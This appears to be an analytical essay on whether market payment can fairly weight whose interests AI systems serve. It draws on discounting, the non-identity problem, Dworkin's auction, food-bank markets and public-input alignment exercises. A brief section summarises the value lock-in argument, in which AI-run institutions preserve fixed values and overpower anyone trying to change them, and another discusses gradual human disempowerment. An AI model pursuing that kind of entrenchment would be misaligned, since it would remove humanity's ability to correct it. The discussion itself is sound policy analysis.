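Investors discount future money to compare it with money today. They divide the future sum by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly interest rate and t is the number of years. A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $2,700 today at 3%, and about $58 at 5%. An investor who discounts at 5% would therefore refuse to spend $100 now to give someone in 2226 a million dollars.

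Part of this discount can be fair. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich as people now. With logarithmic utility, a dollar will then do about 1/52 as much good, which cuts the $1 million to about $19,000 while still counting everyone's welfare equally. To get from $19,000 down to $2,700, one has to count a future person's welfare at about a seventh of a living person's. To get down to $58, one has to count it at about 1/330. (If incomes stop growing, the fair part disappears.)

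The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey objected in 1928 to giving later welfare less weight. He thought individuals may discount the future, but that it was "ethically indefensible" for a government to do so (quoted in Caplin and Leahy, 2023, *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*). The economist Arthur Pigou argued that impatience is no evidence that later pleasures are smaller, since a man who would rather have a treat this year than next will still be glad to have it next year. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate change discounted welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. At that rate, welfare 200 years from now counts 82% as much as welfare today.

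The usual defense of market rates, that they come from what people choose, is fair when people are deciding about their own old age but much weaker when they are deciding about somebody else's life. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz made this defense in 1970, writing that if we accept people's choices between apples and pears, it is hard to see why we should reject their choices between now and later.

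Caplin and Leahy add that interest rates reflect only the preferences of people who take part in the market, mainly wealthy savers. People who would like to borrow but can't, such as a poor family that needs food this month, tend to need money now, so counting them would raise the rate. Counting future generations would lower it, because they would want more left for later. Both groups are missing from the market, and correcting for one omission can make the other worse.

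Caplin and Leahy still make a good argument for using the market rate to guide which projects a government should choose. Suppose a flood barrier costs $10,000 now and will prevent $1 million of damage in 200 years, a return of about 2.3% a year. If the same $10,000 earned 3%, it would grow to $3.7 million, so people in 2226 would be better off with the money than with the barrier. In Caplin and Leahy's model, a government takes a sum from the old and gives it to the young in each period, with interest, until it reaches the generation the government wants to help, so the money doesn't have to stay in a fund for two centuries.

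This works only if every later government keeps up the transfers. Caplin and Leahy accept that a government might build a low-return project because its successors can't easily undo it, though they doubt that future people would want a policy their own government regretted. The $3.7 million also can't bring back an extinct species. The larger limit is that Caplin and Leahy's argument concerns how to help future people, once somebody has decided how much to help them. Market rates can't settle how much we owe future people, because today's rates already reflect how much we have chosen to leave them. In *Intergenerational transfers and the social discount rate* (1993), Howarth and Norgaard find that the path of interest rates varies with what one generation passes to the next.

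Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) argues against framing the problem only as a contest between the living and the unborn, and over shorter periods it is easy to see why. A girl born this year may well be alive in 2110, so discounting the welfare of people in 2110 means discounting hers too.

### Whom would compensation go to?

Courts usually set compensation to make the victim as well off as if the harm had never happened. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* why this standard doesn't work for people in the distant future. Who gets born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, and large policies change whom people meet, where they live and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

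Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for a century and much worse afterward. Hardly anyone alive 200 years later would have been born if the country had conserved. People born into the poorer world can't say that depletion made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. If their lives are worth living, the choice seems to have harmed no one, though most people feel it was wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

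The problem also undermines a natural way to repair the market, which is to count what future people *would* have bid. If people in 2226 could send us bids backed by real money, those born because of depletion would pay nothing for us to have chosen conservation, since they would then never have been born. They might pay us to clean up a particular lake, if they could be sure of still being born. But adding up bids gives no guidance on the choice between depletion and conservation, which most affects how well people live in 2226.

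Parfit thought depletion could still be bad, because we should compare how well off people will be in each future, and it makes no difference that they will be different people. This works if both futures have the same number of people, but he never found a theory that satisfied him for cases where the numbers differ. Wolf proposes a minimum standard, under which we must meet our own needs without leaving later people unable to meet theirs, if we can do so. This rule protects whoever exists, even though our choice affects who that will be.

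Some people reject both replies. In *Intergenerational Justice*, Howarth (2011) describes a view called presentism, which denies that future generations have full moral standing. Presentists can still care about the future, because living people care about their children and grandchildren. But on this view, an unborn person counts only as much as someone alive cares about them. Richard Posner left destitute people in the same position, counting only as much as someone with wealth cares about them.

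### Trustees with offices and no money

Several governments have appointed someone to speak for future people. These representatives get no money to spend on the open market and rely on law and publicity instead.

A 2015 act of the Welsh parliament requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they make decisions and publish recommendations, but can't block a decision. Public bodies must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan to spend more than £1 billion on a motorway south of Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister gave both cost and environmental damage as reasons, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered. Still, having a commissioner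 makes it harder for a government to ignore the long term without anyone noticing.

Hungary's trustee had stronger powers. From 2008, a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations could investigate complaints, demand that polluters stop, and go to court. At the start of 2012, Hungary merged its ombudsmen into one office under a new constitutional system, and the commissioner became a deputy who has to work largely through the chief. The deputy still has some influence. In 2018, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The president had brought the case, and the deputy had spoken out for protecting groundwater.

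The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Member states promise to take the interests of future people into account and plan to review their progress at a meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration isn't legally binding. It mentions a proposal for a special envoy but gives future people no seat, vote or budget.

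Living people choose and pay these trustees, and can weaken them, as Hungary's parliament did. Like donors, trustees have to guess what other people want, and it is easier to guess what they want for clean water than for religion or family life.

Giving a trustee money would increase the trustee's influence. A trustee with a billion dollars could buy land and keep it wild, or outbid a mining company. But somebody alive today would have to choose the amount, as with a donor's budget.

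### Choices that later people can't undo

Later people can respond to most of these mistakes. They can plant more oak if we plant too little, or pull down our buildings if they dislike them. Some writers worry that advanced AI could take this ability away. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do all human mental work would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without error, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years. Past rulers died and their successors departed from their values, but software can be copied exactly and checked against the original. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this danger "value lock-in" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

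Finnveden and colleagues are arguing about what is feasible, and an institution would also need enough power to defeat anyone who wanted to change it. If it had that power, the chain of owners would no longer help. Oak prices today can reflect what people in 2106 will want because those people will be free to decide what they want and pay for it. People who grow up under fixed values may never get to decide what they want, or may want only what the system has taught them to want.

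Discounting also makes a permanent loss look only slightly worse than a long one. Suppose the wrong values would cost later people $1 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, that loss is worth about $19.85 million today if it lasts 100 years and $20 million if it lasts forever. An investor who used that rate would pay at most about $150,000 today to ensure that people could change the values after a century.

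## Would a fairer division of money solve it?

A defender of dollar voting can argue that the rich won their extra votes fairly. Ludwig von Mises accepted in *Human Action* that the rich cast more votes, but wrote that this inequality is "itself the outcome of a previous voting process". In a pure market economy, he argued, people get rich by selling buyers what they want, and they stay rich only while they keep doing it. If he is right, a developer that listens most to its richest customers is respecting the choices of everyone who made those customers rich.

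The argument has some force. Someone who earned $10 million by making a better water pump has probably done more for other people than someone who made a worse one. But what people earn by serving others also depends on how rich those others are. In the example of the three features, a developer who builds A can earn more than one who builds B, although B does 90 times as much good. The developer of A then has more to spend.

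Inheritance is harder to defend. Suppose the pump maker leaves the $10 million to his daughter, who earns 4% a year on it and spends that $400,000. Consumers voted for her father, not for her. In the Mises Institute's *Economic Freedom*, Mises argues that owners have to invest their capital where it serves consumers best, or lose it to people who will. That may be true, but she can pay a fund manager to do it. A better defense is that her father had a right to give away what he earned. But this justifies his gift without showing that she has done anything to deserve 667 times the say of a farmer who spends $600 a year.

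Country of birth affects the wealth of even more people. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and 10 times as rich by the end of the 20th century. A baby born in India in 1999 had done nothing to serve consumers worse than a baby born in Britain. Britain also ruled much of India for a large part of that period, which consumers didn't choose through their spending. Mises could reply that a pure market economy would have neither conquest nor border controls, but that defense wouldn't cover the actual economy in which AI developers' customers got their money.

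Children have no money because they haven't yet had a chance to earn any, so their poverty isn't evidence of how well they serve others. If the market is a daily election, that is some comfort to an adult who can do better tomorrow. But a seven-year-old has to wait years to take part, and someone born in 2100 will arrive long after developers have made their most important choices about today's AI.

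### Equal incomes

Perhaps, then, the fault lies in who holds the money, and payment would be a good guide if people had similar amounts. The 10,500 people who want the three features have a combined income of $65.4 million. If they shared it equally, each would have about $6,229, and their bids would change as follows:

| Feature | Total bids now | Total bids with equal incomes | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
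| A: business emails | $60,000 | $6,000 | 1 |
| B: farming advice | $54,000 | $561,000 | 90 |
| C: emergency aid | $0 | $311,000 | 50 |

The bids now rank the features in the same order as the gains. (People on $6,229 would presumably no longer need emergency aid, so the demand for C would mostly disappear, which is better than building it.)

Mises thought that getting rid of inequality would destroy the market economy. If everyone received $6,229 regardless of what they did, few people would bother to design a better pump. In a chapter of *Human Action* that a blog reposted as *Inequality "is an inherent feature of the market economy"* (2015), he adds that people who demand equality always want more for themselves and never want to share with those who have less. His claim is unfair to some people, but it is awkward for rich countries, because each email user in the example would lose about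 90% of their income.

A more modest plan would equalize only what people can spend on AI. People would still have a reason to work, because they could spend their other income on houses and holidays.

### Dworkin's island

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a fair starting point in a 1981 article on equality of resources. He imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources, each given the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer offers everything on the island for sale, adjusting prices until each item has exactly one buyer. Dworkin considers the result fair if it passes the "envy test", which means that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.

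Giving everyone identical goods would also pass this test, but someone who hates eggs would get as many as someone who loves them. An auction takes people's tastes into account. Suppose Amina and Ben have 100 tokens each, and the auctioneer is selling 10 hours of fast computing and 10 hours with a human tutor. Ben spends 80 tokens on computing and 20 on tutoring, and Amina does the reverse. Both goods then cost 10 tokens an hour, so Ben gets eight hours of computing and two of tutoring, while Amina gets two of computing and eight of tutoring. Each could have bought what the other bought, so neither has reason to envy the other.

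Giving everyone the same number of tokens still wouldn't account for some people needing more than others. If Amina is blind and needs AI to describe every street she walks down, she will spend many of her tokens on information that Ben can see for himself.

Dworkin proposed basing compensation for disability on how much insurance people would buy against it if they had equal money and faced the same risk. The state would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out to people who turn out to be disabled. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* extends this to orphans, but notes that someone who can't work may envy people who can, even after a generous payout, because work brings social and psychological benefits as well as pay. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) also objects that the average policy might not cover a disabled person's housing, food and clothing.

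The scheme offers an answer to the hardest of the three tests, which is whether a market can settle the right amount without outside judgment. In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams argues that hypothetical insurance could help explain how much we owe people who have bad luck, without imposing unreasonable burdens on everyone else and with less reliance on intuition. That is an advantage over simply declaring that the disadvantaged should get more. But nobody buys these policies, so an official has to estimate what people would have bought, and different estimates would give Amina very different budgets.

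### An auction for food banks

The American charity Feeding America has used artificial money to share out donated food since 2005. Prendergast (2017) explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that it previously offered each load to whichever of about 210 regional food banks was at the front of a queue. A food bank moved forward if it had received little food for the number of poor people in its area. This gave each client about the same weight of food, but Feeding America knew little about the three-quarters of the food banks' supplies that came from elsewhere. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

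Prendergast, an economist, joined a group of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and academics that spent more than a year designing a replacement. Many directors feared that a market would favor the privileged over the needy, as Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* describes. If food banks had paid with real money, the best fundraisers could have outbid the rest. The group therefore invented a currency called shares, with these rules:

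1. Each food bank receives shares according to need, which Feeding America estimates from the number of people in the area who live below or not far above the poverty line.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.
3. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day, again according to need.
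4. Nobody can exchange shares for real money.
5. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest. Any food banks can also bid together and split a truckload.
6. Food banks can bid less than zero for food that is hard to place, in which case they receive shares for taking it away.

The bids revealed preferences that Feeding America could hardly have guessed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks with good local supplies bought small amounts of expensive food and left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Prendergast estimates that the food banks with poorer supplies got 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than they would have under an even split.

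The total supply also grew by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, partly because food banks could now sell their own surplus for shares. A committee could hear complaints of unfair treatment, but no food bank had made one by the time Prendergast wrote. One of the designers, a director who had called himself a socialist and said he didn't believe in markets, became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. The auctions were still running twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

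Prendergast helped design the system, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He also had to infer from their purchases which food banks were poorly supplied, and his data cover truckloads, not what anyone ate. Still, 20 years of voluntary bidding would be hard to explain if the food banks found the auctions useless.

Feeding America, not the auctions, decides how much weight each area gets. It does this by counting poor people, and an area with twice the estimated need gets twice the shares. The auctions determine only which food goes where. Each food bank bids on behalf of its clients, who don't bid themselves.

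### Equal budgets for AI

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose using Dworkin's auction for AI. They imagine that people have personal AI agents that bargain with one another. If two agents want to book the same holiday home for the same week, the one that gives way receives virtual currency from the other and can spend it later on something its owner cares about more. If every owner starts with the same amount of this currency, a rich owner can't simply outbid a poor one. Agents could also bid for computing power, private datasets and faster service.

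Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a related idea in a 2024 interview. Each person might get a slice of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate. A developer could also give equal budgets to the labelers who put prices on AI answers, an option Whitfill and Slocum left for future work.

Whether to allow resale is a difficult question for all these schemes. Suppose a farmer on $600 a year receives AI credits that he could sell for $20, and the best use he has for them is farming advice worth $6 to him. He is $14 better off if he sells, but his influence over the AI then passes to the buyer. A ban on resale would protect his influence but deny him the $14. Feeding America could ban resale with little harm because food banks want food anyway. Tomašev and colleagues think people might be able to exchange agents' currency for ordinary money, but only under rules that stop this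 from defeating the currency's purpose.

Artificial money also worked for Feeding America because donors had already provided the food. An AI developer has to pay for chips and electricity with real money, so it has little reason to care about credits unless somebody redeems them. Redeeming $50 a year for everyone alive would cost governments around $415 billion, more than half of what the World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The 811 million people in extreme poverty would control about $41 billion of it, which would get developers' attention. But a government that redeems credits is buying on people's behalf, much as donors bought vaccines, and it has to decide how much each person gets.

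Equal credits don't guarantee equal bargaining power either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their owners, so a rich person with a better agent might still get more for the same credits. They also accept that the auction assumes everyone takes part, and that people without agents would need another arrangement. Two billion people are offline and couldn't use their credits.

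If every living person got a budget, children would hold about 29% of the credits, and adults would have to spend the youngest children's share for them. Feeding America offered to bid for any food bank that found the auctions too difficult, but food banks accepted only for short periods when a director was on vacation. Toddlers couldn't choose to do their own bidding as those food banks did. People not yet born could get a share only through a trustee, who couldn't save it for them as computing power because unused computing time can't be stored.

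Whether a fairer division of money helps also depends on what is being divided up. Prendergast thinks the food auctions worked partly because new food arrives every day, so a food bank that loses one auction can try again soon. The same is true of computing time, but not of a model's default behavior, which everyone shares and which a developer may not change for months.

### If work stops paying

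So far, the question has been how to divide money that people mostly earn by working, but AI could change how they get it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that for over a century about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labor, while consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money, and people have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep employing people will lose out to companies that don't. Income will then go mostly to the owners of AI systems and of the land, energy and machines those systems use.

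People could lose influence this way without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy triples in size while labor's share falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages stay the same, but workers' share of the dollar votes falls by two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute version, in which AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when laborers couldn't afford the rising price of rice.

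One objection is that the owners of capital are people too, and include anyone with a pension fund. This weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. To support that claim, Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that AI systems come to make most economic decisions. But a shift from wages to profits would still move dollar votes further away from the poor, because very few people living on $3 a day own shares in a chipmaker.

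Many economists also doubt that work will disappear, because earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created others. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, contrast this with the view of many AI researchers, who expect systems that can do most or all mental work and could cause mass unemployment. They note that the lower forecasts of AI's economic effects consider only models roughly as capable as GPT-4, from 2023. This is a good reason to distrust those forecasts, though it doesn't prove the alarming ones right. O'Neill and colleagues, who criticize economic growth as a goal, argue that mass unemployment would require measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

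A basic income would preserve ordinary people's dollar votes only as long as governments kept paying it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their work. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it collects large revenues from oil and still answers to its voters, though it was a democracy long before it found the oil.

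### Which jobs are at risk?

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. These figures, which aren't forecasts of job losses, rest on an index that Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) describe in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint study by researchers at the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. The index uses a survey of 1,640 workers, expert opinion and AI models to score nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations by how feasible it seems for generative AI to do them. A job is at risk if its tasks have high scores on average, especially if the scores vary little. If the average is lower and the scores vary more, AI is more likely to help the worker than to replace them. About 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income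 ones fall into this second group.

The estimates don't account for whether replacing a worker would save the employer money, and in low-wage countries it often won't. Gmyrek and colleagues also find that workers in developing countries do less analytical work than people with the same job titles in rich countries, so the index probably overstates AI's effects in developing countries.

Even so, 4.5% may understate the importance of these jobs. They are mostly office jobs, which have been a route to a decent income, especially for women. People who do them usually have internet access, even in poor countries, so AI could replace these workers fairly quickly. But people without internet access hold 67 million of the 442 million jobs in the study that AI could improve. Poor countries may therefore lose jobs to AI before they see its benefits.

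By 2026, researchers had found harm mainly to people starting their careers. Gmyrek and colleagues cite an American study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to their less exposed peers. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced job postings in China and India, with entry-level workers the worst affected. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but other studies find that AI has no measurable effect on outsourcing or may increase it. These findings don't amount to a collapse in labor income, although a fall in hiring would take time to reduce total wages.

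AI can also give poor people more to spend. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers as much as $560 each. That would nearly double the spending money, and so the dollar votes, of a farmer on $600. But the benefits don't always go to those with the least. An AI business adviser that Kenyans used on WhatsApp helped only the small firms that were already doing well.

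In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so their share of the world's dollar votes would rise less than half as fast as it would without AI.

If AI eventually replaced most labor, young people would have the most to lose. Nearly everyone is born without money, but most can expect to sell their work one day, so even a poor child may eventually have dollar votes. A child born in 2060, when work might no longer pay, would have only what their parents owned or what a government chose to give them.

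## Is the fault in weighting by payment, or in any method of counting people?

The argument that payment weighting has a basic defect rests on four premises:

1. A target for AI behavior should consider everyone the AI seriously affects.
2. Payment weighting counts people only through money.
3. Some of the people affected can't hold or spend money.
4. Deciding how much someone should spend for them takes a judgment that spending can't supply.

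If all four are true, payment can't be the basis of the target. Payment could still be useful within limits that somebody sets by other means, as the food banks' artificial currency is.

### Does an AI have to consider outsiders?

The first premise resembles a principle from democratic theory, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began by pointing out that a group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote. Something else has to settle the membership, and Goodin thought people's interests were the best candidate.

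It is hard to say who is affected, though. Suppose a developer considers building the farming advice, feature B in the earlier example, and decides against it. The farmers' lives go on as before, so in one sense the decision didn't affect them. But the opposite decision would have, and the farmers might have brought it about if they'd had a say. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any of the possible decisions could affect, which for many decisions is nearly everyone in the world.

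The natural objection is that an AI is a product, and that laws and rights protect outsiders, so they don't need a share in its design. Robert Nozick gave the classic defense of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote on whom she marries. Nozick held that people are similarly entitled to decide what to do with property they acquired justly, provided they don't violate anyone's rights. On this view, a developer may ignore Hausa farmers when designing an AI, just as a novelist may write only for adults.

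This is a good objection to giving everyone a vote, but the premise requires only that everyone be considered. The woman doesn't owe her suitors a vote, though she shouldn't lie to them. Developers already instruct their models, in written rules, to care about people who aren't customers, so companies at least think they can provide consideration without a vote.

Under Nozick's theory, the developer's right to its product also depends on how it got its materials. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that developers trained today's models on copyrighted works and personal data, often without consent or payment. A developer could address this by buying licenses, but until it does, some of the outsiders have a claim on the product that Nozick would have to take seriously.

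Legal protection is a weaker answer than it sounds. Kenyan families had laws and a government to protect them, but a public authority still used an AI model that overcharged the poorest of them. LaCroix gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. It learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police have been, so it sends more police to neighborhoods that already had too many. The residents didn't buy the software and can't switch to a competitor. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, argues that cities should treat such systems as civic infrastructure and give residents the right to see how they work, help design them and challenge the results.

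Relying on the law, even where it works well, concedes much of the argument, because how much outsiders count is then decided outside the market, as in the lawsuits over children's safety. Customers' spending determines only what the law leaves open.

The word "seriously" in the premise also matters. An app that writes birthday poems hardly affects anyone but its users, so its maker can reasonably let their spending guide how it behaves. A model that a billion people use, or that a government uses to bill families for health care, is much less like a novel.

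### Buyers who care about other people

The second premise, that payment weighting counts people only through money, seems to overlook altruism. Buyers care about others, and even slight concern could be enough to change the outcome. Suppose each of the 1,000 people who want better business emails cares about a destitute stranger's welfare one thirty-thousandth as much as about their own. The 500 people who want help with emergency aid would gain 0.1 each, or 50 in total. Each email user would then bid about $60,000 × 50/30,000, or $100, to have that feature built. Together they would bid $100,000, more than the $60,000 they bid for the emails.

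The actual sum would be smaller if some of them let the others pay, and, as with Posner's exception, it depends on how the email users feel. If they resented people who claim aid, the formula would produce negative bids, and a developer who followed those bids would have a reason to make claiming harder. So the premise needs a small correction, which doesn't weaken the argument. Payment weighting counts a person only through money, either their own or that of someone who cares about them.

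The third premise, that some people can't hold or spend money, doesn't apply to many poor adults, since giving them cash is enough to bring them into the market. But toddlers and people not yet born can't choose what to buy even with money, and the argument needs only one such group. Somebody would have to decide how much money a trustee gets to spend for them, and the fourth premise is that no amount of spending can settle this.

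### The same problem for voting

A defender of payment can answer that the fourth premise applies to every method of counting people. Before an election, somebody has to decide who may vote, and Goodin's puzzle shows that this can't be decided by holding the election. The defender can then argue that if this doesn't discredit voting, it shouldn't discredit payment either.

Voting also requires deciding beforehand how to combine the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 voters who rank three options, here called X, Y and Z.

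| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes move to their next choice, Z drops out and X beats Y by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Because these preferences form a circle, the method drops the narrowest majority (X over Y), and Y wins. All three rules are respectable, but they produce different winners from the same ballots.

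So the objection is right in theory. How strongly it supports weighting by payment depends on whom voting leaves out in practice. AI developers and their partners have now run several public exercises that make it possible to check this.

### A public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran one of the first such exercises in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. They trained a second model in the same way on a constitution that Anthropic had written.

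*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but the researchers had tried to protect minorities. They sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then scored each proposal by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed, the proposal scored 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665. The cutoff was about 0.723, so the proposal failed, even if the first group was far larger.

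Under this formula, the smaller group can block a proposal, giving it much more power than poor people have in a market. But the formula can't protect people who weren't in the sample, because it only multiplies the shares of groups that voted.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large drop in bias about disability. It did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution it used for Claude 3. Disabled people have lower incomes on average, so weighting by payment would tend to give them less weight. In this exercise,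 they gained consideration through other people's votes as well as their own.

The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded the Americans who knew least about AI. The exercise was also online and open only to adults, which excluded children and people without internet access. Huang and colleagues recommend more time and teaching for communities that have had little contact with AI, which would help include the people the filter removed.

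Public input has not become the main source of Anthropic's rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models, other contributors and outside reviewers.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's Model Spec and found about 80% agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

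OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It chose the questions and made the final decisions, and it warned that the public was less likely to change rules that had more authority over other rules. Participants therefore had some influence over details but little over fundamentals.

Participants also had to be able to read English. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where few people read English. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, turned participants' reasons into criteria for judging answers. For this request, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. That criterion is missing from OpenAI's shorter list, which keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant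 views among their participants. To test the criteria, they recruited 982 people, including 297 new participants from 31 countries. The wider recruitment helps, but it doesn't ensure that the people an answer describes had any part in judging it.

Neither account mentions recruiting children. OpenAI also concedes that participants judged answers without weighing principles against each other, and gives the example of judging erotica without considering children's safety. If anyone considered children's interests, it was OpenAI's staff when they reviewed the results.

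### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to reach more of the world. Its Global Dialogues bring together about 1,000 people from more than 70 countries every two months, according to Prolific, the company that recruits them. The sessions are online and last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that the organization ran six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in total, and planned to add more countries in the Global South in 2026 and to question some of the same people repeatedly.

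The effect on AI models is harder to trace than in the other two exercises. The organization reports that Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to question their assumptions and decide what to test. Such influence is several steps away from changing how a model behaves.

Prolific recruits adults through the internet and pays them electronically, so it misses people who are offline and is hard for people without accounts to join. None of the three exercises came close to matching the world's population. In a group of 1,000 people that did, about 240 would be offline, 290 would be under 18, and 100 would live in extreme poverty, with some people in more than one of these groups.

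A larger sample wouldn't fix this problem. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. That is enough people to compare individual states, but the survey included nobody in Nigeria.

Going out to find people works better. The UN Development Programme interviewed about 1,000 people per country, mostly by telephone, for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*. A phone call can reach someone who has never been online, though not the many people in poor countries who have no phone. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organization that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Workers there wrote and judged more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, on subjects including farming and health. OpenAI has listed recruiting people across the digital divide among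 the difficulties its grant recipients faced, so developers know about the problem. Solving it takes money and effort but doesn't require a new kind of vote.

Small children can't take part by telephone either. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI affects, and suggest in a footnote that small children may need others to represent them. Their parents could vote for them. People not yet born would need a trustee, and none of the exercises appointed one.

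### Giving some participants more weight

When a sample has too few people from some group, statisticians often count each of them more heavily. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies this idea to AI training. The researchers started with 1,394 people who had rated chatbots' answers and given details about themselves. An algorithm then drew a panel of 145 by lottery, with quotas to ensure that any panel drawn would resemble American adults in seven respects: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

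They used the lottery to train two models. One learned only from the ratings of a single winning panel. The other learned from everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of winning a place. On average over many lotteries, the two methods have the same objective. The lottery also makes the minimum chance of selection for people from scarce groups as high as the quotas allow, and treats people with identical details the same.

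The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge answers to 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from Huang and colleagues' exercise. In 62% of comparisons, it preferred the panel's model to one trained on all the ratings equally. It preferred the reweighted model in only 52%. The panel's bigger advantage may be partly due to chance in the single draw, since the two methods have the same target on average. The constitution used as the standard for both models also came from a group that excluded people unfamiliar with AI.

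Two details limit what this kind of balance can do for poor people. Income wasn't among the seven characteristics, so a panel could meet every quota and still have too few poor members. And only 56 of the 145 people on the "American" panel were recorded as being in the United States, since a retired British Protestant could take the place of a retired American one. This is a reasonable shortcut for an experiment, but people of the same age and religion may still have different opinions about health insurance.

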